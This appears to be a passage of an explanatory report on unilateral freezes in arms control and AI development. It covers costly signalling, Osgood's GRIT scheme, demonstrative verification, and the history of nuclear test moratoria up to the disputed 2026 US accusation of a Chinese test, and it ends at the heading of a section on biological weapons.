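# Unilateral Restraint in AI Agreements When Compliance Is Hard to Monitor

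## What a unilateral freeze is and why a rival might believe it

Unilateral restraint means that one party stops or limits an activity without a binding promise that others will do the same. The party is usually a state and the activity is usually military, such as testing a weapon or producing the material for it. When a state openly declares that it is stopping but keeps the right to start again, diplomats call this a moratorium. It is also called a "freeze" or a "pause". Governments have used moratoria since the early decades of the nuclear arms race, and states and companies competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) could now use them too. A company could stop training larger models, or a government could order its laboratories to stop, in the hope that a rival sees this as an offer of cooperation and reciprocates. But the rival may have no good way to check whether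 the work has really stopped.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines unilateral initiatives as measures that one state or a group of states takes to reduce or eliminate arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". Under this definition, a state can still hope that others will reciprocate. Many freezes come with an open invitation to match them, and some with a hint that they will end if nobody does. In a commentary on moratoria for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, arms-control specialist Simon Cleobury writes that a moratorium binds a state politically but not legally. He thinks most states treat political and legal commitments as having the same effect. That seems generous, since he also grants that a state can revoke a moratorium at any time.

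### How a freeze differs from a treaty and from a trade

A unilateral freeze can set the same limit as a treaty, but a treaty also places a legal duty on both sides and gives them an agreed procedure for proving compliance. New START capped the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and provided for inspections and data exchanges. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, both governments pledged to stay under the treaty's ceilings but stopped the inspections and data exchanges. Patton and Podvig (2025) point out in *Verification Without a Treaty* that the commitment became difficult to verify, although the ceilings had not changed.

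In a reciprocal exchange, each side responds to the other's steps, so the exchange isn't unilateral even though there is no treaty. People confuse such exchanges with unilateral restraint. When an advisory board to the US State Department recommended "reciprocal unilateral measures", a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) objected that the board was proposing reciprocal reductions without a formal agreement. The best-known precedent, the American and Soviet warhead cuts of 1991, started as one side's initiative and became an exchange within a week.

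A freeze can also be a term of an agreement. One side suspends an activity as a condition for opening talks, as Iran did with uranium enrichment, and receives something in return. The other side has accepted a text that defines what must stop, and it can complain of a breach. A party that freezes alone writes the definition itself, and the rival may think it too narrow.

States usually act alone because it is faster. Negotiations take years, whereas a leader can declare a moratorium in an afternoon. Bidgood and Revill also stress that each state can fit its measure to its own forces, which helps when two arsenals differ. Governments turn to unilateral steps when talks have stalled, or when they distrust each other too much to act together even where their interests overlap. Leaders also respond to domestic pressure. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush faced demands to honour a promise to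 cut the deficit, and Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral arms cuts gave him a fast way to save money.

Governments sometimes restrain themselves for reasons unrelated to reassuring anyone. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a think-tank study of why weapons bans succeed or fail, describes how Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers caught carrying it. If a government that announces a freeze has its own reasons to stop, it has probably stopped, but a rival can infer less from the freeze about how that government will behave toward it once those reasons lapse.

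Bidgood and Revill also list drawbacks to acting alone. Rivals don't have to reciprocate, and governments have often dismissed such offers as propaganda. The flexibility that lets a leader start a freeze quickly also lets the next leader end it quickly, with destabilising effects. Unilateral measures also typically lack an agreed way to check compliance.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. If a government that has stopped and one that has not can say "We have stopped" equally easily, a rival learns nothing from the statement. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate, so it gives the rival information about intent. Some American officials considered the Soviet test moratorium of 1985 cheap talk because they believed that Moscow had just completed its round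 of tests.

A laboratory experiment by the economist Nick Feltovich suggests that words achieve little by themselves. In his trust game, an investor decides whether to hand money to an allocator, who then decides how much of the proceeds to give back. A purely selfish allocator would keep everything, so in theory the investor should never invest. Before deciding, some investors received a message from the allocator, some observed the allocator's previous decision, and some got both. Observation raised cooperation substantially, while messages had little effect. The subjects were students, not governments, but a government that can hear a rival's promise and can't see its past conduct is in a similar position to the investors who received only a message.

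Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands, and most later work on costly signals starts from this distinction. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the money. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if he later fails to follow through, typically because voters or other domestic audiences will punish him. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered part of an answer. Mobilising troops sinks costs but also ties hands by improving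 the odds of winning, and in a model with both effects bluffing becomes possible again.

These models concern threats, whereas a freeze has to persuade a rival that the sender will hold back. A concession large enough to convince the rival may also be large enough for it to exploit, and scholars disagree about whether a state can avoid this problem. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the dispute, offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two well-meaning states end up competing. Their opponents reply that a well-meaning state can always find a concession large enough to be credible but small enough to risk.

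A freeze also fits awkwardly into Fearon's two categories, since much of its cost builds up month by month while work is stopped. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four kinds of cost, based on when they fall and whether they depend on the sender's later conduct. Installment costs fall in the future regardless of what the rival does. Reducible costs fall at the outset, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. He also warned that a sender may stop bearing installment costs, in which case it needs some way of tying its hands as well.

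Applied to a freeze, the four kinds differ in how well they survive bad monitoring:

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Example in a freeze | Can a secret cheat escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset, whatever follows | Demolishing a production plant | No |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after a broken promise | A leader's public pledge to voters and allies | Yes, unless someone finds out |
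| Installment | Throughout the freeze | Tests not run, output lost | Yes, by quietly resuming work |
| Reducible | At the outset, with recovery for good conduct | A deposit that a third party returns after some years | Yes, because the deposit comes back too |

Only the demolished plant keeps its force when nobody can look inside the others. A moratorium, being reversible by definition, rarely involves demolishing anything.

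### Osgood's scheme for starting an exchange

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed how a state might begin reducing tensions despite deep mistrust. He called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse.

1. One side states publicly that it intends to lower tension through a series of steps.
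2. It announces a specific concession before making it. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes these concessions as small and reversible enough not to endanger the security of the side that makes them.
3. It invites the rival to reciprocate, without making the concession depend on the answer.
4. It carries out the concession as announced, even if the rival has done nothing.
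5. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. The risk grows only as fast as the response, and the steps vary in kind. In the summary by the Basel Peace Office, a successful series ends in détente.
6. If the rival exploits a concession, the initiating side retaliates to a limited extent.

The fourth step is central to the scheme, although it looks naive. The initiating side repeatedly does what it said it would do, without getting anything in return, and so builds a record that the rival can compare with the announcements. This works only if the rival can see what was done.

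President Kennedy's initiative of June 1963 met that condition. He announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country tested. Such a test would have been very hard to hide. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (2014), the Soviet government printed his speech in full in its two main newspapers and stopped jamming an American broadcast of it, and Premier Khrushchev then matched the halt.

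Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested the scheme in a laboratory experiment. Thirty-two groups and thirty-two individuals each played thirty rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each played against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of intent and announced each choice, with some retaliation against exploitation. A competitive opponent used the same kind of announcement to deceive. A third played tit-for-tat, copying the player's last move without announcing anything, and a control opponent cooperated half the time.

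GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other three, from both groups and individuals. Its lead disappeared toward the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents cooperated steadily and announced nothing. So announcements seem to speed up cooperation, but steady good behaviour eventually draws as much without them. The result is encouraging, but the setting was easy because players in a repeated game of this type learn what the other side chose and can spot a deceitful announcement within a round. The experiment doesn't show how well GRIT works when the other side can't see the announced concession.

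### When a false pledge pays

A small invented example shows how much hangs on visibility. Its figures are illustrative and describe no real case. A party that has no intention of stopping considers declaring a freeze anyway. If the rival believes the pledge and never discovers the truth, the party gains 3, because it works on while the rival relaxes. If the rival catches it, it loses 5 in trust, sanctions or a renewed race. Making no pledge yields 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival detects the breach. The false pledge pays while

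$$3(1-q) > 5q,$$

which is to say while $q$ is below 3/8, or 0.375. At a detection probability of 0.1 the lie is worth 2.2 on average. At 0.6 it loses 1.8.

It is natural to read this as a point about enforcement: weak monitoring lets cheats get away with it. But the rival can do the same sum on the day of the announcement, before anyone has cheated. Suppose that it thinks the other side equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If $q$ is 0.6, an insincere party keeps quiet, so a pledge can only come from a sincere one, and the rival should move from even odds to near certainty. If $q$ is 0.1, both kinds of party make the pledge. The rival hears it either way and remains at even odds. **The pledge has told it nothing, even if the party that made it keeps every word.**

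That is the sense in which poor monitoring weakens the signal itself. The honest party suffers most, since it bears the full cost of stopping and cannot set itself apart from an imitator who bears none. (The gain of 3 does depend on the rival's belief. As the rival grows sceptical the lie pays less, some impostors stop bothering, and a pledge recovers a little of its meaning. The direction of the effect stays the same.)

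For any gain $G$ and loss $L$ the threshold is $G/(G+L)$, so heavier penalties can make up for weak monitoring, but they have to be much heavier. With $q$ at 0.1, the loss would have to exceed 27, nine times the gain, before the false pledge stopped being worthwhile. Time helps more, because a rival with an independent one-in-ten chance of detection each year has about a 41 per cent chance over five years, which passes the threshold. This may explain Cleobury's view that a moratorium becomes more valuable the longer a state adheres to it.

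More time to detect cheating helps only if the cheater cannot gain an advantage before being caught. Arms-control specialists call a secret or sudden resumption a breakout when it aims to gain an advantage before others can respond. The response window runs from the start of the breakout until it is too late to respond. Detection after the window closes should not count toward $q$.

### Where the chance of detection comes from

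Without an agreement, a rival depends mostly on national technical means, which are a state's own instruments, such as satellites and seismometers, for watching another state without its cooperation. States run these continuously, with or without a treaty. Patton and Podvig add that the instruments are less conclusive than people assume, because somebody still has to judge what the information means. That judgment depends on how open the other state is and how it has behaved under earlier commitments. It is also political, since the same facts can lead to a public accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on the state of relations.

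The party that has stopped can try to raise $q$ against itself. Patton and Podvig call this demonstrative verification, meaning evidence of compliance that a state offers on its own initiative, in a form that can withstand a challenge. An invited visit is a simple version, but they want something stricter, with a clearly stated obligation, a published protocol and monitoring tools that anyone can use, above all commercial satellites.

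In their example, a state with 300 missile silos pledges to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of all the silos and a coded list of the 200 that it says are empty. The code commits the state to the second list without revealing which silos are on it. Every six months a public source of random numbers, possibly a lottery draw, picks one entry from the coded list. The state decodes that entry and opens the silo about a day later for satellites to photograph, which leaves too little time to remove a missile.

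Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles loaded and passes off the extra fifty silos as empty. Each draw then has a one-in-four chance of landing on a loaded silo, and the two draws made each year have about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one. That would be enough to deter the liar in the invented example. The state could unload the extra missiles before each draw and reload them afterwards, but by Patton and Podvig's count this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which would be burdensome and hard to hide.

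The method works because a silo has a lid and a missile is large. Patton and Podvig accept that relying on remote monitoring limits what it can achieve. Voluntary openness in general is also weak because the state decides what to show, and a suspicious rival can always ask about the rest or decline to come and look.

### Breaches in plain sight and breaches behind a fence

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile launched from the Earth's surface to strike a satellite in orbit. A destructive test leaves debris that endangers other spacecraft. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct such tests. As Cleobury says, a breach would be obvious, so $q$ is close to 1 and almost any penalty is enough to make a false pledge not worth making. He also warns that a state could technically keep the pledge while secretly building up its capability to test, then revoke the moratorium when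 ready. Outsiders might well miss this preparation, even though they would see the test itself.

A rival can fully believe a freeze and still decline to join it. Sarah Erickson, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, reports that the UN General Assembly took up the commitment in a December 2022 resolution, 54 companies in 17 countries endorsed it, and Italy proposed in 2025 considering a legally binding form. Yet the other major space-faring states, whose participation matters most, had still not matched it, even though it was visible to them. Cleobury's explanation is that no country opposes the idea in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative.

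The production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible, is much harder to monitor. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have declared moratoria on producing it for weapons, but China, India and Pakistan have not. Production takes place inside industrial plants, where satellites don't readily detect it, and Cleobury finds it hard to know whether the countries that declared moratoria have stopped.

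Patton and Podvig are more confident, though their reasons vary by country. France dismantled its plants and invited observers to watch, which is a visible sunk cost. Russia and the United States shut down their dedicated plutonium reactors under a bilateral agreement that allows partial verification. Nothing comparable covers Russian uranium. Russia still operates the enrichment plants that once served its weapons programme, and Patton and Podvig rest their confidence on the large military stock it already holds. In the terms of the example, they are arguing that $G$ is small, not that $q$ is high, because a state with more uranium than it needs gains little by making more in secret. This argument is sound for Russian uranium, but it would not apply to a state that was short of the material, or to any activity in which more always helps.

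AI resembles the enrichment plant more than the anti-satellite missile. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, which can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks uses much the same compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers of an old one. The absence of a new product does not prove that training has stopped either, because a developer can use a model inside its own organisation without releasing it (internal deployment). CNAS describes AI as a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, so a state that wanted to prove its sincerity by taking apart its facilities, as France did with its enrichment plant,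 would have to dismantle a good part of its ordinary computing industry.

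## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

Nuclear tests are harder to detect than anti-satellite missile tests but easier to detect than uranium enrichment. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect a large underground explosion, but a very small one can be mistaken for an earthquake or a quarry blast. Governments have suspended testing on their own several times since 1958, so there is a long record of how a halt fares when rivals can monitor most, but not all, testing.

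### The halt of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced a halt to its testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow. Both countries continued testing, and the Soviet Union had resumed by the autumn. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. All three powers hurried to test before that date. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions in the first days of November and then stopped as well. None of the three tested again for almost three years, although no treaty required them to stop.

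Aircraft could detect atmospheric tests by collecting their radioactive debris far from the site. Underground tests were harder to monitor. The United States had carried out its first fully contained one only in September 1957, so seismologists had very little data. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and judged that a network of about 170 stations, not yet built, could monitor explosions down to about five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen kilotons.)

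The experts also had to distinguish recording a tremor (detection) from deciding whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it (identification). Identification is much harder when the signal is weak. For doubtful events, the experts wanted inspectors to visit the site.

Their estimate soon looked too optimistic. American underground tests in October 1958 had produced weaker signals than expected, so the planned network would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off an explosion inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, could in theory muffle it by a factor of about 300. The Americans asked for more inspections, and the Soviets treated the request as a cover for spying.

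Washington could not rule out small Soviet underground tests during the halt, though the list of tests that Russia published decades later shows none. Meanwhile, in 1960 and 1961, the US laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a chain reaction began but released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The administration held that these were not nuclear explosions, but Moscow might have disagreed if it had known about them.

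The halt ended openly. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It set off about fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States responded with underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

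Moscow itself announced that it was resuming tests, so better seismometers would not have helped. American intelligence had missed the preparation, which must have taken months. Cleobury noticed the same weakness in the anti-satellite pledge. In March 1962, President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

That conclusion persisted into the Reagan administration. Bidgood and Revill cite the memoirs of Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, who recalled that Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Their recollection omitted Eisenhower's declaration that the United States was no longer bound, but they were right that the Soviet Union had used a period of declared restraint to prepare a massive test series.

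In the meantime, the powers agreed to ban only the kinds of tests they could monitor. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which followed Kennedy's initiative of June 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing continued underground, where compliance was hardest to check.

### Gorbachev's nineteen months

Mikhail Gorbachev first proposed a halt in a private letter to Reagan on 10 June 1985, three months after taking office. He suggested that both countries stop testing as soon as possible. On 28 July he wrote to Reagan again to say that the Soviet Union would stop alone. The halt would run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. Soviet television and the news agency TASS announced the halt on 29 July.

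The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium anyway. He renewed it in January 1986, as part of a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2000, and again in May, in a speech about the Chernobyl accident. He extended it again in August and in January 1987, and ended it only after an American test that February. According to Bidgood and Revill, the Soviet Union went 19 months without testing, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests.

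Washington had several reasons for refusing, and they were not equally good.

One objection to the Soviet moratorium was that Moscow gave up little by halting its tests. Some officials believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the moratorium began, and Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had finished their tests and had no more to do. This was a fair objection to a five-month moratorium, but it became weaker with each renewal because results from one series of tests can't replace further testing indefinitely.

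The two countries were also at different stages of building weapons. The American modernisation programme had begun in 1981 and included the revived B-1 bomber and the new MX missile. The Soviet programme dated from the late 1970s and had slowed. A joint halt would therefore have interrupted the American programme midway. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

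The timing of the announcement did further damage, because the letter arrived only a day before the broadcast and officials in Washington took the halt for a publicity exercise. Matlock later wrote that Moscow usually proceeded this way when it expected no agreement. The Americans then acted very similarly, rushing out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that they could present it as a counter-offer. A White House spokesman repeated the invitation to reporters shortly before Gorbachev's announcement. TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

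All of this might suggest that better presentation or a better-timed halt would have brought a different answer. Reagan's directive of December 1985 makes that doubtful. He concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. That reason had nothing to do with whether Gorbachev was sincere. **Washington could have believed every word of the moratorium and still gone on testing.**

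### What the moratorium caused

Three years after the moratorium began, American and Soviet scientists were measuring explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 both countries ratified two old treaties on testing. The order of events does not support crediting the moratorium with these developments.

The main treaty was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but had not come into force by 1985. In a summary on Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon writes that it was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The Reagan administration wanted better ways of measuring yield before it would ratify this treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. In a speech to the United Nations in September 1984, almost a year before Gorbachev's halt, Reagan proposed that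 the two countries visit each other's test sites. The American invitation of July 1985 repeated that proposal.

Experts from the two countries then met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the governments agreed to open full negotiations on testing. Teams visited the Nevada and Semipalatinsk sites in January 1988, and the Joint Verification Experiment followed that August and September. Each country exploded a device at its own site while scientists from the other measured the yield. The scientists recorded how fast the shock wave crushed a cable they had placed in a hole near the device, and they could compare the result with readings from distant seismometers.

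The experiment needed two nuclear explosions, so it could not have taken place while the Soviet moratorium was in force. Gorbachev had asked for a halt to testing, but the treaties that the experiment helped bring into force allowed testing to continue below a ceiling, an outcome Washington had long wanted.

Bidgood and Revill find that the initiative produced no joint moratorium or new legal limits while it lasted, but that it seems to have helped bring testing back onto the agenda. That is plausible, since the expert meetings began during the halt. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom they cite, argued that Moscow's persistence despite American refusal began to reduce Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman saw an effect on the American public, on allies and on a few officials.

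These effects are hard to isolate because relations had been improving since late 1984, arms talks had reopened in March 1985, and Gorbachev was making other concessions. Even if he had kept testing but done everything else the same, the joint experiment might well have happened. Osgood's scheme fits Collins's account well, but a single case can't show that the scheme produced these effects.

The halt also led to an early example of demonstrative verification. In July 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet government had long treated foreign instruments at its test sites as espionage. The scientists could not rule out that a test had gone undetected, but their presence showed that the government would now allow some foreign monitoring.

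### A halt that outlasted its treaty

The Soviet Union conducted its last test on 24 October 1990, in the Arctic. A year later, as part of reciprocal arms cuts with President Bush, Gorbachev declared another one-year moratorium, which Russia later extended. The US Congress imposed a halt in 1992. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop too. France suspended testing in 1992, resumed in 1995 for a final series, and stopped for good in early 1996. China continued testing until July 1996.

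The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature two months later. By late 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China have signed but not ratified the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, which it described as restoring the balance with the United States.

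The halt in nuclear testing still rests largely on national pledges, and it has lasted surprisingly well. North Korea carried out the most recent full-scale test in 2017. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda says the period since then is the longest without such a test since 1945.

The simplest explanation is that the United States has the least to gain from more tests because it has already conducted the most. It set off over half of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, and it now maintains its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments that build on those data. Specialists quoted in Stephen Losey's *Experts* (2025), an article for Defense News, agreed that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. In the terms of the previous section's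 invented example, Washington's gain from cheating is small. The same reasoning implies that China, which had conducted only 45 tests when it stopped, has more to gain. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) suggests that this small number of tests could be one reason for China to want larger ones.

In his commentary for RSIS, Cleobury argues that ending the halt has also become more politically damaging because the world now treats not testing as a norm. Each government also knows that if it tested, others would soon follow. Russia has said repeatedly that it would test if the United States did. That threat makes the halt more stable while every government believes the others are keeping it, but less stable once one of them doubts it.

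### What the monitoring network detects

The treaty's monitoring system is already running, although the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation building the system, described its state in Elena Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. More than 90 per cent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready. The system records tremors in the ground, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans and radioactive particles or gases. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and completed the last of them in December 2023, just after withdrawing its ratification. It still sends the data to Vienna, where every signatory can use them.

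The designers wanted the system to detect explosions of 1,000 tons. According to Floyd, it now detects explosions of 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, anywhere in the world. In 1958, the experts had hoped that a network not yet built would detect explosions of 5,000 tons.

Seismologists can detect smaller explosions at a known test site than elsewhere, because they can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions there. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory that such comparisons may reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

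Muffling, however, makes a test harder to detect. The strongest effect on record, in a cavity in salt, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. Liang reports that a 2012 study by the US National Academies put the figure for rock at 20 to 40. China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, where a muffled test of 300 tons would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. The global network might miss it. Well-placed instruments could record a tremor, but their data might not be enough to identify the cause.

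Liang also sets out what a state could learn from tests too small to detect reliably. Together with Floyd's account, this gives a rough picture of where the difficulty lies:

| Size of explosion | What a tester could gain | What outsiders can establish without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above a self-sustaining chain reaction | Safety data, checks on design software, some simple fission designs | Very little |
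| Up to 100 tons | Safety tests, low-yield fission devices | Possibly a tremor near a known site, with an uncertain cause |
| 100 to 1,000 tons | Improved implosion designs, proof tests of compact weapons | An explosion anywhere from 500 tons, unless the tester muffles it |

The gains at the top of the table are modest, especially for a state with a long test record, but those at the bottom are substantial.

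Floyd expects the threshold to fall further, but he told Chernenko that the system will never register explosions near zero. To address this limit, the treaty would let a state demand an explanation of a suspicious event and then request an on-site inspection at short notice. But this procedure becomes available only when the treaty enters into force.

There is also disagreement about what counts as an explosion. Weapons laboratories carry out "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States regards these as permitted. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar at Middlebury College, pointed out to NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and he thinks China and Russia may read it as allowing a very small chain reaction. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), however, maintains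 that all five long-established nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. Both could be right if the governments agreed on this in the negotiations and their laboratories later took a looser view.

The rule bans nuclear explosions of any yield, but monitoring instruments can reliably detect them worldwide only from 500 tons. A government can therefore be confident that its rivals have not resumed full-scale testing and still suspect them of conducting smaller tests. Raising the legal limit to a level that instruments can check would not remove the problem. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty set its limit at 150 kilotons, and the US Senate still argued for years over Soviet cheating because nobody could measure yields near that limit precisely enough. A higher limit would also permit the smaller tests that a zero-yield ban is meant to stop.

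### The accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast episode recorded a few days later, Lewis and Stein (2025) tried to work out what he meant. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear devices. Some people thought the order referred to nuclear explosions and others thought it referred to missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

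In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests in breach of their own moratoria. The text of his speech is in the Conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). American compliance reports had already accused Russia of tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. DiNanno said that China had conducted an explosive test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

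TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that data from Kazakhstan showed a magnitude 2.75 explosion at 09:18 Greenwich time. Yeaw said there was very little chance that it was anything else.

Independent seismologists were far less sure. Floyd stated the same day that his network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, whereas Yeaw had spoken of a single explosion. Floyd said both events were far below 500 tons and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a small signal from the region at the time of the alleged explosion. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is typical of an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it.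 NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Lewis had earlier searched the public seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosion near the site.

IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined satellite images of Lop Nur and reached no firm conclusion either. China has dug new tunnels there, but tunnels can be used for both permitted and forbidden experiments. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a note from a Polish foreign-policy institute, said in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

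China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. On 11 February, its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited an earlier statement by Floyd that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The lack of a detection and a tremor of uncertain origin are both weak evidence about whether China conducted a test that small. The United States may have secret intelligence that would settle the question, but outsiders who haven't seen it have no good grounds for accepting or rejecting the charge with confidence.

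### Where the halt stands in late 2026

The accusation concerns one small event, but the American response could affect the whole halt in testing. Yeaw said that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis. He ruled out a return to giant atmospheric explosions and gave no date, leaving the decision to Trump. If Trump took the alleged Chinese test as his standard, he might order an explosion that other countries' instruments could barely detect. It would still be the first acknowledged American nuclear test since 1992.

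On 24 September 2026, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, the state news agency Sputnik reported in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). She said Russia was keeping its own moratorium but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory carried out real nuclear tests. She did not say whether a very small test would count. In mid-November, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and promised a proportionate response, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Floyd fears a domino effect in which some states resume testing and others test for the first time.

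The Arms Control Association noted in October that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations and that no state was openly violating the treaty. Its director, Daryl Kimball, argued that even if China had tested in secret, an American test would be no wiser. He also expected Congress and the public to strongly oppose an American test.

The United States has been trying to narrow the gap in detection. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel and recorded it with seismometers, sound sensors and gas samplers. The experiment was meant to improve the detection of muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). Better models would help identify tests, but not much at yields near zero. American experiments also arouse suspicion. At a November meeting of the test-ban organisation,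 Iran's representative questioned whether subcritical experiments were compatible with the treaty, according to *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* from Mehr News, an Iranian state-linked agency.

Access to the test sites would improve monitoring more than another seismometer would. Kimball's association and other groups proposed voluntary measures at the sites in 2005, but some governments called the idea premature. In 2023 the head of the NNSA raised the possibility that countries could observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A chain reaction gives off neutrons, so the detectors could show whether even a very small experiment had stayed subcritical. They could not monitor experiments in a tunnel to which the host had not invited observers.

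The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspected test sites. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised one in Namibia by searching for traces of a fictional test. No state can yet request an inspection of Lop Nur, China's test site, because the treaty is not in force.

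## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the secret Soviet programme

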